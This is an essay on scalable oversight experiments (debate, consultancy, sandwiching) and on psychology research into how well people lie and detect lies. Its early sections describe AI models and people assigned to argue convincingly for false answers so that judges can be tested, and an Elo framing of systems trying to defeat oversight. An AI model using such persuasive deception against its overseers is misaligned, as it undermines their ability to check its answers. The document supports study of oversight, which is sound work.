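# How well people produce convincing falsehoods, and what this means for studies of AI oversight

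## Why a study of oversight needs someone to lie

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Developers need these methods because of how they train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used technique, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. When the raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, training rewards answers that merely look right.

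Researchers have proposed several ways around this and tested some of them in experiments. Typically, a person or a model has to decide which of two answers is true, while someone who knows the truth argues for the false one. In many of the earlier experiments, the one arguing for the false answer was a person instructed to lie. The results therefore depend partly on how good people are at making others believe false things.

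The definition of scalable oversight has stayed fairly stable. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, described it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes it as the problem of a bounded overseer who has to evaluate and steer a more capable system while using far fewer resources than that system does.

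### What such a study measures

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. One story follows a space pilot called Si Pond, and the question is what showed his humbleness. The right answer is that he did not realise people in a smart bar would treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. A writer who had read the story argued for the wrong answer and supported it with genuine quotations: Pond did not share other people's idea of a decent income, he would sooner retire on little money than fly more trips, and he would have liked something more tangible than a watch. Someone else argued for the right answer. The judge had 90 seconds with the story, too little time to read it, before choosing an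 answer.

In most oversight studies, the experimenters know the answer to a question, but the judge, who may be a person or a model, does not and cannot find it without help. An informed party provides that help but may be assigned to argue for the false answer, in which case they are called the adversary. *Judge accuracy* is the share of the judge's decisions that match the known truth. With two answers to choose from, a judge who flips a coin will be right 50% of the time on average, so 50% is the baseline for judge accuracy.

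An oversight experiment without a liar mostly measures how honest the adviser already was. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a protocol in which a model chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. On the paper's sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would score above 90% without doing any overseeing. If the same model had to argue for the false answer half the time, the judge's score would drop to 50%.

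### Sandwiching, debate and consultancy

Oversight methods are meant for systems that know more than any person does, but nobody can grade a judge's answers without knowing the correct ones. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a solution she called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then test whether the less capable group can use the model to reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In the standard illustration, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or opening a textbook, and clinicians only grade the result. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by replacing the experts with answer keys from existing multiple-choice datasets. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive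 Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software, with a user who can neither fully specify nor check the program and an expert who only evaluates it.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed *debate* in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge awards the win to the one who said the most true and useful things. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater has a reason to bring up whatever the other left out, so the judge does not need to know about passports in advance. The scheme depends on the paper's claim that "it is harder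 to lie than to refute a lie."

In the original proposal, nobody has to lie, because the debaters choose their own answers and may even choose the same one. For experiments, though, Irving and colleagues assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie. They did this partly because two human debaters might both be inclined to tell the truth, which would leave nothing to test. The other reason was that if the honest debater wins against *any* liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to win will end up honest. That argument requires the honest debater to beat every possible liar, but an experiment only includes particular ones.

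*Consultancy* is debate without the second debater. A single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is false half the time, and the judge can ask questions before deciding. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed it as a baseline for debate and as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person also deals with one expert who may be unreliable. Accuracy in consultancy is the average of how often the judge accepts the true answer from an honest adviser and how often the judge rejects the false answer from a dishonest one. A judge who accepts 80% of the true answers and 30% of the false ones scores 75%. The 30% is the *deception success rate*, which depends as much on the advisers as on the judge.

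### Why people played the liar

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed testing debate with people in every role, as two debaters and a judge. At the time, AI systems were far from able to hold a real debate in ordinary language, and researchers had tried debate only on toy problems. But much of the uncertainty was about people. A good judge might follow an argument she could never have produced herself, and so reach answers beyond her own ability, but one with strong biases might reward the debater who played to them, in which case debate would make matters worse. Irving and Askell thought researchers could find out which was more likely without waiting for better machines. Their design resembles the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly plays the part of a computer, except that the substitution would not be secret.

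Irving and Askell had already built a small prototype. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge cannot see, and one of them lies about which animal it is. Both can talk and draw rectangles on the hidden image, and each may reveal a single pixel, which is the only evidence in the game that cannot be false. In informal play the honest debater usually won, by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions until one pixel settled it. Irving and Askell did not put much weight on this result. They noticed that a judge could ruin the game by giving each side 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because a human liar has to invent details quickly while the honest player can read them off the image, and an AI system might not have that difficulty.

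Their trials with expert debaters were no more conclusive. In one, on a question in theoretical computer science, even the layperson who had sat through the debate picked the liar, because they had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never noticed. In a later debate, on quantum computing, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest side. These are anecdotes, but they show how much the outcome can depend on details of the format.

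Later studies recruited their liars more systematically. To collect data for training models to argue, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced freelance writers and paid a bonus each time a judge chose the answer the writer had defended. Michael and colleagues recruited debaters from the New York University debate team, whom they described as a "proxy for future, powerful AI systems". They also tried GPT-4 in the same roles, and it argued so badly for wrong answers that judges did better when it lied than when it told the truth. They suspected that its training to be helpful and honest was part of the reason, and perhaps their own prompts too.

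Models can now fill these roles, so experimenters no longer need people to lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and for the consultant, with 507 human participants across its experiments. The topics were obscure scientific developments, and by design about half the judges started with a false general belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. But some of the best-known evidence that debate works came from experiments in which people did the lying, and replacing them with a model raises the same question of how convincingly the model lies.

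### One number, three ingredients

The question is how much a judge's accuracy depends on who was lying. An accuracy score reflects the judge, the task and the set of liars together, so it can change when the liars change, even if the judge is no better or worse than before.

The first debate experiment, which involved no people, shows this. Irving and colleagues trained a program to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4% of the time. They then had an honest and a dishonest player take turns choosing the pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could leave the digit open and win on any wrong guess. The judge and the images were the same, so the difference came from the liar's greater freedom. The test was about as demanding as one could ask for,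 because the computer searched for good moves and tried all nine false digits for each image, crediting the liar with a win if any of them worked. Nobody can search the possible misleading arguments about a short story in that way.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, build the dependence into their mathematics. They treat oversight as a game and give each side an Elo rating, the measure of playing strength familiar from chess. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and the system trying to defeat oversight has rating $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

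$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Under the Elo formula used in chess, an overseer rated 200 points above its opponent wins about 76% of the time. If the opponent were 400 points stronger, the same overseer would win about 24% of the time. Real judges and liars may not follow this formula, but it shows that an overseer's success rate is incomplete without information about the opponent's skill.

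Irving and Askell wanted to know whether the *winning* strategy in a debate is honest. Before anyone had run the larger experiments, they warned that debaters picked at random might make honesty look successful only because nobody had practised lying. Poor play by the liars alone would be worse than poor play by everyone, since an honest win might then be no evidence about the judge. Michael and colleagues, whose judges reached 84% accuracy in debates, concede that this "may have resulted in part due to mistakes by the dishonest debater". They add that such mistakes are hard to find in the transcripts. A reader would have to think of a lie that nobody told, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it.

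Honest debaters make mistakes too. In many of the debates that went wrong, Michael and colleagues found that the honest side had failed to use important evidence. Better debaters on both sides might therefore raise accuracy, as Michael and colleagues expect. Since weak liars inflate the accuracy figure while weak truth-tellers lower it, we can't tell from a single percentage which effect is larger.

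Changing the score doesn't remove the problem either. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose replacing judge accuracy with the log of the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, minus the log of the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing an agent argue for that. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The score doesn't depend on how often an adviser lies, but it does depend on how well, because the 0.6 depends partly on the skill of the liar used in the experiment. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume current models can simulate misaligned behaviour "reasonably well".

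### Two ways of being good at lying

"How well people lie" covers two abilities that are easy to confuse. One is seeming honest. A dinner guest who disliked the soup but tells the host it was delicious needs only this ability, because the host cannot check whether the guest liked it and has to judge by the guest's face and voice and how quickly the praise came.

The other ability is making a false answer convincing despite the evidence against it. A driver who ran a red light might write to the insurer that it was green. The person handling the claim never sees the driver, so a blush can't give the lie away. But the other driver has written too, there may be a witness, and the cars are dented in particular places. The false account has to fit all this evidence better than the true account, which fits it without effort.

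Oversight studies mostly call for the second ability, often by design. Irving and Askell wanted experimenters to remove "tells", such as tone of voice, eye contact and the extra time a lie takes to construct, because an AI system might show none of them. Michael and colleagues held back each debater's text until both had submitted, since the dishonest one often took longer. Laboratory research on lie detection has mostly concerned the first ability, and people seem good at it, since judges average only about 54% accuracy. That figure shouldn't be applied to oversight studies, because someone can keep a straight face and still fail to find the best wrong reading of a 5,000-word story, or the three true quotations that would make it convincing. Irving and Askell had a similar worry about using specialists as debaters. They thought specialists outside law, politics and philosophy might be "experts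 only in trying to tell the truth", with no training in building a misleading story that holds together.

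## Laboratory experiments on catching liars

For decades, psychologists have studied the first of these abilities, seeming honest, with much the same experiment. One group of participants, the senders, make statements that the experimenters know to be true or false. A second group, the judges, see or hear the statements and say which are lies. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) followed this design closely in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*.

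Research assistants filmed interviews with 14 acquaintances whose stories they could verify. Each acquaintance described two bad experiences, such as an accident or a crime, one real and one invented. The interviewer always asked the same open questions about what happened, how it felt, and what the person did about it. The recordings lasted 95 seconds on average. Online, 246 judges then each assessed eight statements, four of them lies, each by a different person. Some judges watched the videos, while others only heard the sound or read a transcript. They rated each statement's credibility from 1 to 10 and then chose between "truthful" and "deceptive". They couldn't question the speakers or check whether the events had happened.

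In other versions, the senders have something to hide. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, used statements from a mock crime in which some students stole a copy of an exam and others looked for a place to study. All the students then told an interviewer they had been looking for a place to study.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges assessed statements by 4,435 people. It left out studies in which judges had training, a polygraph or some other aid, or already knew the person they were judging. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds. On average, judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

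Accuracy varies little from study to study. Of 292 groups of judges who had to answer "lie" or "truth", fewer than one in seven averaged above 60%, and the best average was 73%. The extreme scores came mostly from studies with few judgments, where luck has the most influence. Bond and DePaulo think chance is the most likely explanation when a researcher reports a detection rate of about 70%.

If judges catch 47% of lies, they believe the other 53%, and they believe 61% of true statements. The average sender is therefore believed only about eight percentage points less often when lying than when telling the truth, but isn't especially convincing when honest either. A sender's *detectability* is how often judges classify that person's lies and truths correctly, and a sender's *credibility* is how often judges believe that person, lying or not. If judges always believed a sender, that sender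 would have perfect credibility, and the judges would be right about exactly half of a set of statements split evenly between lies and truths.

### Truth bias and the share of lies

Judges in these studies called about 56% of statements true, although normally only half were. This tendency to call statements true more often than they are is *truth bias*. It explains why judges do better on truths than on lies, a pattern that researchers call the veracity effect. It also makes overall accuracy depend on how many lies the experimenters include. If a fraction $p$ of the statements are lies, and judges classify 47% of lies and 61% of truths correctly, their accuracy is

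$$A = 0.47p + 0.61(1-p)$$

If half of 1,000 statements are lies, and judges spot 235 of the 500 lies and recognise 305 of the 500 truths, they are right 540 times, or 54%. If only 100 of the statements are lies, judges with the same success rates spot 47 of the lies and recognise 549 of the 900 truths, so they are right 596 times, or almost 60%. Their accuracy rises because more of the statements are truths, which they tend to get right, even though they are no better at telling lies from truths.

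Their accusations are much less reliable in the second set, where only 47 of the 398 statements they call lies are lies, compared with 235 of 430 in the balanced set. Someone who believed every statement would score 90% on the second set while detecting no lies.

*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Serota, Park and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments, with 568 participants in total, that varied the share of lies. In each experiment, accuracy at telling lies from truths rose roughly linearly with the share of truths.

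Lies probably make up a smaller share of everyday conversation than of a laboratory set. The communication researcher Timothy Levine reports that most people lie infrequently and that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. Laboratory studies usually use equal numbers of lies and truths, and the 54% figure applies to that mix. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (Levine and Serota, 2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data to examine truth bias and the implications of this practice. Bond and DePaulo estimated that judges would be right about 60% of the time where almost nobody lied and 48% where almost everybody did. They cautioned that people probably become more suspicious where they expect lies, which would change the shares of lies (47%) and truths (61%) they judge correctly. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they generally recognised fewer of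 the truths.

Consultancy has the same even mix of true and false answers, so a trusting judge accepts too many false ones there too. In debate, a judge's readiness to believe people favours neither side, because the judge can't believe both debaters.

### Wrong cues or weak cues

Psychologists have offered two explanations for the low accuracy. Both concern *cues*, the features of speech, behaviour or text that differ between lies and truths. Judges may rely on the wrong features, or lies may differ too little from truths for anyone to do much better.

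The first explanation fits what people say about liars. Levine (2018) describes an industry that sells training in reading nonverbal cues, and most people believe such cues exist. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief about liars in 51 of them was that their gaze gives them away. But gaze is almost useless as a cue. DePaulo and colleagues (2003) combined 120 studies of 158 possible cues and found that most had no reliable connection with lying and that the rest were mostly weak. Liars gave somewhat fewer details, told slightly less plausible and less logical stories, and spoke at a higher pitch. Fidgeting, blushing and stumbling over words did not reliably distinguish them from honest people.

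*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested the two explanations against each other using the *lens model*, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study judgments about things that people can't observe directly. People infer a lie from cues, much as a doctor infers cancer from symptoms. The model separates the link between the hidden fact and the cues from the link between the cues and the judgment.

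Hartwig and Bond measured accuracy as the correlation between whether a statement was a lie and whether judges thought it was, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the model this correlation is the product of three numbers:

$$r_{\text{accuracy}} = R_{\text{lie}} \times R_{\text{judgment}} \times G$$

$R_{\text{lie}}$ measures how well a statistical formula can predict from the cues which statements are lies. $R_{\text{judgment}}$ measures how well a formula can predict the judges' verdicts from the same cues, and it is high when judges use cues consistently. $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it would be low if judges relied on the wrong cues.

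From earlier studies, Hartwig and Bond estimated $R_{\text{lie}}$ at 0.36 and $R_{\text{judgment}}$ at 0.63. The accuracy correlation was known to be about 0.21. Dividing that by both estimates gives a $G$ of 0.93, so judges seem to use roughly the right cues. Weighting the cues perfectly ($G = 1$) would raise the accuracy correlation only to 0.23. In other fields where researchers have applied the model, cues predict the fact being judged with an average correlation of 0.80. If cues predicted lies that well, the accuracy correlation would be 0.47 without any improvement in the judges.

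The figure for $G$ needs some care because it is calculated by division rather than measured directly, and the calculation assumes that the two formulas' errors are unrelated. When Hartwig and Bond instead used estimates from other fields of how such errors are related, they obtained a $G$ between 0.73 and 0.86, which is still high.

Comparing individual cues leads to a similar conclusion without the assumption. Across 57 cues, those more strongly linked to lying also tended to be more strongly linked to judges' suspicions, with a correlation of 0.59. The table gives examples. A negative number means that lies, or the statements judges took for lies, had less of the feature.

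| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with judges suspecting a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Number of details | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Plausibility | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| Ambivalence | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Nervousness | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Eye contact | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Gaze aversion | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Judges are mostly right about whether a cue suggests lying or honesty, but they give it far too much weight. For example, they treat an implausible story as a far better sign of lying than it is. Eye contact influences their verdicts less than most other cues do, even though people often mention it in surveys.

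Lies contain some information that judges fail to use. In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) pooled 144 samples in which researchers had used statistical formulas to predict lies from two or more cues. They estimated that such formulas would classify about 68% of new statements correctly. But to build one, a researcher needs many statements from similar situations and has to know which are lies, and a judge who meets a stranger for a minute doesn't have that data.

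### What makes lies easier or harder to catch

The medium has little effect on judges' accuracy as long as they can follow the words. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo combined, judges were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53% with sound alone and 54% with both. In experiments that compared formats directly, judges who read transcripts did about as well as those who heard sound or watched ordinary video. Bogaard and colleagues expected visible behaviour to distract judges and make them less accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. On this evidence, judges lose very little when a written debate hides the debaters' voices and faces, as Irving and Askell recommended.

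Preparation helps liars slightly. In 15 studies that varied it, judges were about 0.14 standard deviations worse at telling lies from truths when senders had time to prepare, and the planned statements seemed a little more truthful. Comparisons between studies gave less consistent results. Familiarity with a sender helps judges, who averaged 56% accuracy when they had encountered the sender's statements before and 52% when they had not.

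Professional experience makes almost no difference to how well people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo's data included 2,842 police officers, psychiatrists, auditors and other people whose work exposes them to lies. In 19 studies, experts and laypeople judged the same statements, and the experts did no better. Across the wider set of studies, the experts were more suspicious. People who are more suspicious but no better at telling lies from truth catch more liars but also accuse more honest people.

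Training has a modest effect. Hauch and colleagues (2014) pooled 30 studies and found an average improvement of about a third of a standard deviation ($g \approx 0.33$). Hartwig and Bond suggest that courses on cues achieve so little because trainees already use most of the right ones. They also mention an experiment by Levine and colleagues (2005) in which bogus training, about features unrelated to lying, slightly improved judges' performance. Genuine training may therefore help partly by making judges try harder.

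### High stakes and unspoken suspicions

Some critics doubt that a student with nothing to lose lies in the same way as a suspect who may go to prison. Ten Brinke, Porter and Baker (2012) argued that people telling serious lies may show more signs of lying, because they badly want to look credible and have a complicated story to maintain. If so, people lie less convincingly when the stakes are high than laboratory experiments suggest.

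In 20 studies that varied senders' motivation, Bond and DePaulo found that judges told lies from truths slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, when senders had a reason to want to be believed. But when they compared studies with motivated senders to studies without, accuracy was almost identical, at 53.9% and 53.4%. Judges did believe motivated senders less often, calling 53% of their statements true, compared with 57% for other senders. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who fear disbelief come to resemble the popular image of a liar, even when they are telling the truth.

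The later analysis by Hartwig and Bond is a more direct test, because it includes 16 samples of highly motivated senders, most of whom were covering up a crime in a real investigation. Statistical formulas predicted their lies about as well as those of senders with no special motivation, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.54. Strong emotion made no significant difference either. Sixteen samples is a small number, and serious lies might still have different cues from trivial ones, but these results give little reason to think the cues are stronger.

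Another criticism is that experimenters ask for the wrong kind of answer, because people may sense a lie but fail to identify it when asked for a verdict. Hartwig and Bond report that judges tend to feel more confident after a true statement than after a false one, whichever verdict they give. They also describe a study of close relationships in which judges felt more suspicious during lies even though their explicit verdicts were inaccurate. Researchers who favour such indirect measures accept that the effects are small by conventional standards. Hartwig and Bond doubt that trusting intuition would help much, since intuition relies on the same weak cues.

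### Judging by detail alone

A simpler proposal is to have judges use only the best single cue. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) report in *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity* that truth tellers typically give more details than liars, by about 0.55 standard deviations. Most people don't know this. When Bogaard and colleagues asked their participants, 35% thought that liars give less detail and 37% thought that liars give more.

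Lob and colleagues told some judges to rate how detailed each statement was from 0 to 10, and to call it true if they rated it 6 or higher. Other judges could decide however they liked. In the first experiment, 109 participants judged 12 statements from the mock crime. Those given this rule were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for those without it. The experiment gave no clear evidence that reading the statements was better than watching them.

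For a second experiment, with 88 participants, Lob and colleagues chose one set of videos in which the honest students tended to look away and the liars held the interviewer's gaze. The rule brought no clear advantage on this set, where judges with the rule scored 59.5% and the others 56.8%. On another set, where gaze did not differ, judges with the rule scored 83.5% and the others 57.1%. Lob and colleagues conclude that misleading eye contact can interfere even with judges who are supposed to ignore it. That may be right, but the difference in detail, which is the cue the rule relies on, was also smaller in the set with misleading gaze. Interviewers rated the truths in that set only two points more detailed than the lies, compared with four points in the other set.

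The 83.5% figure is compatible with the idea that weak cues limit judges, because it comes from only eight videos, in which the lies had unusually little detail. The rule also reduced inconsistent use of cues, the second-largest limit in Hartwig and Bond's equation, because judges followed it 97% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how well people can do with a strong cue and a fixed rule, but not that lies in general have a cue that strong.

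Vrij and colleagues add that practitioners often tell them that a total count of details is useless. Judging accounts by that count would also fail against a liar who could add convincing details at will. In the mock crime, students had to improvise an account in front of an interviewer, which isn't a problem for an adversary with hours to write or for a language model.

### When judges can ask and check

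Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch a lie by watching the liar. Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked people how they had discovered a lie, and the answers rarely concerned the liar's behaviour at the time. People took days, weeks or even months to discover the lie, and they relied on physical evidence or other people's accounts. Bond and DePaulo acknowledge that the standard experiment excludes all of this. Judges have to decide on the spot, don't know what the sender stands to gain, and have no independent facts to compare with the story.

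Levine and several other researchers have therefore turned from watching liars to questioning them. But in Bond and DePaulo's data, people who merely talked with the sender were no better at detecting lies than onlookers were, and they were more inclined to believe what they heard. So the questions have to make lying harder, for example by asking for the story in reverse order, which is demanding for someone already working to keep an invention consistent. Hartwig and Bond cite an experiment in which judges became more accurate when senders had to do this.

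Another method uses evidence that the liar doesn't know about. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2005) had every sender handle a briefcase, and the liars also stole a wallet from it. In one version, the interviewer began by saying that the sender's fingerprints were on the briefcase. Both liars and truth tellers then gave a plausible explanation, such as having moved it while looking for something, and judges could not tell the true denials from the false ones. In the other, the interviewer kept the fingerprints secret and first asked whether the sender had seen or touched a briefcase. Liars often denied having been near it, which the fingerprints contradicted.

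The liars had the same theft to hide both times, but they could build a story around the evidence only when it was in front of them. Otherwise they guessed wrong about what they needed to explain. Senders in the standard experiment never face this difficulty. Hartwig and Bond point out that most of them run no risk of anyone challenging particular details or disproving the story with outside information.

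Under those conditions, ordinary people, many of them students with no special incentive, can tell a short lie that strangers barely distinguish from the truth. This is only partly due to skill, because people telling the truth can't prove their stories either. On video, a true account of a car accident looks much like an invented one when the judge can't see the car, and judges reject nearly 40% of true statements.

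An adversary in an oversight study usually has to defend a false answer about material that someone else can consult. A person who can convincingly describe an invented accident might still have no reply when an opposing debater quotes the sentence that rules out the false answer.

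## How much liars differ from one another

An average accuracy of 54% in detecting lies could mean that all liars are slightly detectable, or that a few give themselves away completely while the rest go undetected. Researchers who recruit a dozen people to lie in an experiment need to know which is true, because in the second case the result depends on which people they happen to recruit.

In a second meta-analysis, *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, Bond and DePaulo (2008) used 247 samples to estimate how much people differ as judges and as senders, after removing differences due to chance.

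### Judges barely differ, but senders do

The results of a lie-detection experiment fit into a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each sender. Each cell holds one verdict, "lie" or "truth". The share of correct verdicts in a row is that judge's accuracy, and the share in a column is that sender's detectability. The share of "truth" verdicts, correct or not, is the judge's truth bias in a row and the sender's credibility in a column.

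These averages would vary even if everyone were identical. A judge with a 54% chance of being right each time might get six statements out of 16 right on one day and eleven on another. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's true accuracy, $p$ is the average accuracy and each person's score rests on $n$ judgments, then roughly

$$\text{observed variance} \approx \sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

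With $p = 0.54$ and $n = 16$, the second term alone gives a standard deviation of about 12.5 percentage points. That term shrinks as $n$ grows, while $\sigma^2$ stays the same, so the two can be separated by comparing results across studies. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) describes Bond and DePaulo's approach this way.

After the correction, judges' ability had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, so a judge two standard deviations above the average would be right less than 56% of the time. Bond and DePaulo also found that the best judges did no better than would be expected from luck. If 41 judges, all with a true accuracy of 54%, assess 16 statements each, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of them gets 13 or more right, a score of over 80%. Some researchers have described exceptional lie detectors as "wizards", and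 a few studies found above-chance scores among secret service agents and clinical psychologists, but an impressive score on a short test is weak evidence of talent.

Law and colleagues report that in Bond and DePaulo's data, accuracy at spotting lies and accuracy at recognising truths had a correlation of −0.09, so judges who caught more lies were, if anything, slightly worse with truths. Someone with real skill at spotting lies should do well at both. The table shows the estimated reliability of each of the four measures. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and indicates how far a person's score reflects something stable about that person. Researchers usually want about 0.70.

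| Measure | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 0.22 |
| Judge's truth bias | 0.75 |
| Sender's detectability | 0.70 |
| Sender's credibility | 0.81 |

A second formula gives lower figures, especially for truth bias (0.43), but credibility still ranks highest and judges' accuracy lowest. Bond and DePaulo concluded that the outcome of a judgment depends more on the liar's credibility than on any other difference between individuals.

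*The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* (Levine, Daiku and Masip, 2022) reports that the standard deviation in accuracy was about seven times as large for senders as for judges. The researchers found a similar pattern in their own data set. Fifty people each answered eight short questions, on topics such as their favourite holiday destination or their parents' jobs, and lied in about half of their answers. Everyone then judged everyone else. After excluding judgments by friends who already knew the truth, the researchers had 19,348 judgments.

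Average accuracy was 55%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across senders and 3 across judges. Each person's accuracy is based on about 390 judgments, so by the formula above, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Luck can therefore explain most of the variation among judges but very little of the variation among senders.

Law and colleagues tried to make differences in people's ability to detect lies easier to find. They had 123 psychology students in Sydney judge whether 12 senders were lying in German, which the students did not understand, so that they could rely only on voices and faces. They also tested the students' intelligence, hearing, personality and ability to read emotions. They still found no differences in ability to detect lies, and a second study with 117 German speakers gave the same result. Twelve senders are too few to establish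 much about how senders differ, but the finding about judges is consistent with Bond and DePaulo's.

### A few transparent liars

In a 2010 chapter, *A Few Transparent Liars*, Levine proposed an explanation for the 54% average. He writes in *Deception and Deception Detection* that a small proportion of people are "really bad liars who usually give themselves away", while most people lie well enough that judges can only guess. On this account, accuracy is slightly above chance because every sample of senders is likely to contain one or two of the bad liars.

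In the simplest version, judges always classify a share $t$ of senders correctly and are right half the time about everyone else. Their accuracy is then

$$A = t + \frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t}{2}$$

For $A$ to be 54%, $t$ must be 8%. In a group of 100 senders, judges would be right about all eight transparent ones and, on average, 46 of the other 92.

The 8% is best read as a minimum. If bad liars give themselves away only when they lie, and judges have to guess about the true half of their statements, the share of bad liars has to be 16%. If they give themselves away in only some of their lies, it has to be higher still.

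An average accuracy of 54% can't confirm this account, because many other mixtures of senders would also produce it. A better test is how much accuracy varies from sender to sender. In the data from the 50 people who judged one another, 55% accuracy would require five transparent senders, with judges right 100% of the time about them and about 50% of the time about the other 45. The standard deviation across senders would then be 15 points, almost twice the 8 points that Levine, Daiku and Masip measured. The version in which people are transparent only when lying fits better. It requires ten such senders, about whom judges are right 75% of the time overall, and implies a standard deviation of 10 points. The data therefore suggest a larger group of people who give themselves away slightly, rather than a handful who can't lie at all.

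The account also requires the same people to give themselves away consistently. If a sender is easy to read in one statement and impossible to read in the next, transparency is a property of the statement rather than the sender. Many experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they don't separate the effect of the sender from the effect of the statement.

*Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* (Volz, Reinhard and Müller, 2023) separated the effects of these three factors, using several statements from each sender and more than 45,000 judgments. *Are some people better liars, or are some lies more convincing?* (Young, 2023) describes the set-up. Eighty students and staff at Miami University each made four videos. In two, they truthfully spoke well of someone they liked and badly of someone they disliked. In the other two, they lied by pretending to feel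 the opposite. Almost 3,000 judges watched 16 statements each.

Senders did not differ in how often judges got their statements right. Differences between judges accounted for less than 0.01% of the variance in accuracy, and differences between individual statements accounted for 21%. Most of that 21%, 16.8 percentage points, came from whether the statement was true. Judges believed 71% of the truths and 69% of the lies, so they were usually right about truths and wrong about lies.

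This is the strongest evidence against transparent liars, although judges in the experiment were right only 51% of the time, so there was little transparency to explain. By Levine's arithmetic, that accuracy means 2% of the senders were transparent, or one or two people out of 80. If 8% of the population were completely transparent, a random group of 80 would contain so few only about 4% of the time. So either these senders were unusual, or lying was easier in this task than in most, or the share is smaller than 8%. The senders may have been unusual, since Volz and colleagues acknowledge that they were young and many were psychology students, which may have made them unusually alike.

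Levine writes in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* (2019) that cues differ from person to person, situation to situation and message to message, which allows for variation within a person. If most of the variation is between messages, hiring a "good liar" is less useful than it sounds, and an experimenter needs several lies from each person to learn how well that person lies.

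### Looking honest

Levine's other explanation is *demeanour*, or how honest a person seems overall. In his 2011 work with Serota and others, this depended on 11 behaviours and impressions that tend to occur together. Some people seem sincere and others shifty, and for most people this has little to do with whether they are telling the truth.

Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, calls senders *matched* when honest people look honest or liars look dishonest. Smooth liars and awkward truth tellers are *mismatched*, and judges consistently misjudge them.

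Differences in how believable speakers are can change judges' accuracy even when the judges cannot detect lies. Suppose judges believe Anna 75% of the time and Ben 45% of the time, whether or not the speaker is lying. If Anna tells only truths and Ben tells an equal number of lies, judges classify 75% of the truths and 55% of the lies correctly, or 65% overall. If Anna and Ben swap roles, judges behave the same way but classify only 45% of the truths and 25% of the lies correctly, or 35% overall. If Anna and Ben each tell equal numbers of truths and lies, accuracy is 50%.

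Levine and his colleagues did this with real senders. They picked people whom judges tended to believe or doubt, then assembled matched and mismatched sets. Judges were more accurate with the matched sets, and Levine reports designing experiments that "reliably produce below-chance accuracy". Even training judges to look for the wrong cues does not push their accuracy below chance, so such a result is hard to get by misleading them.

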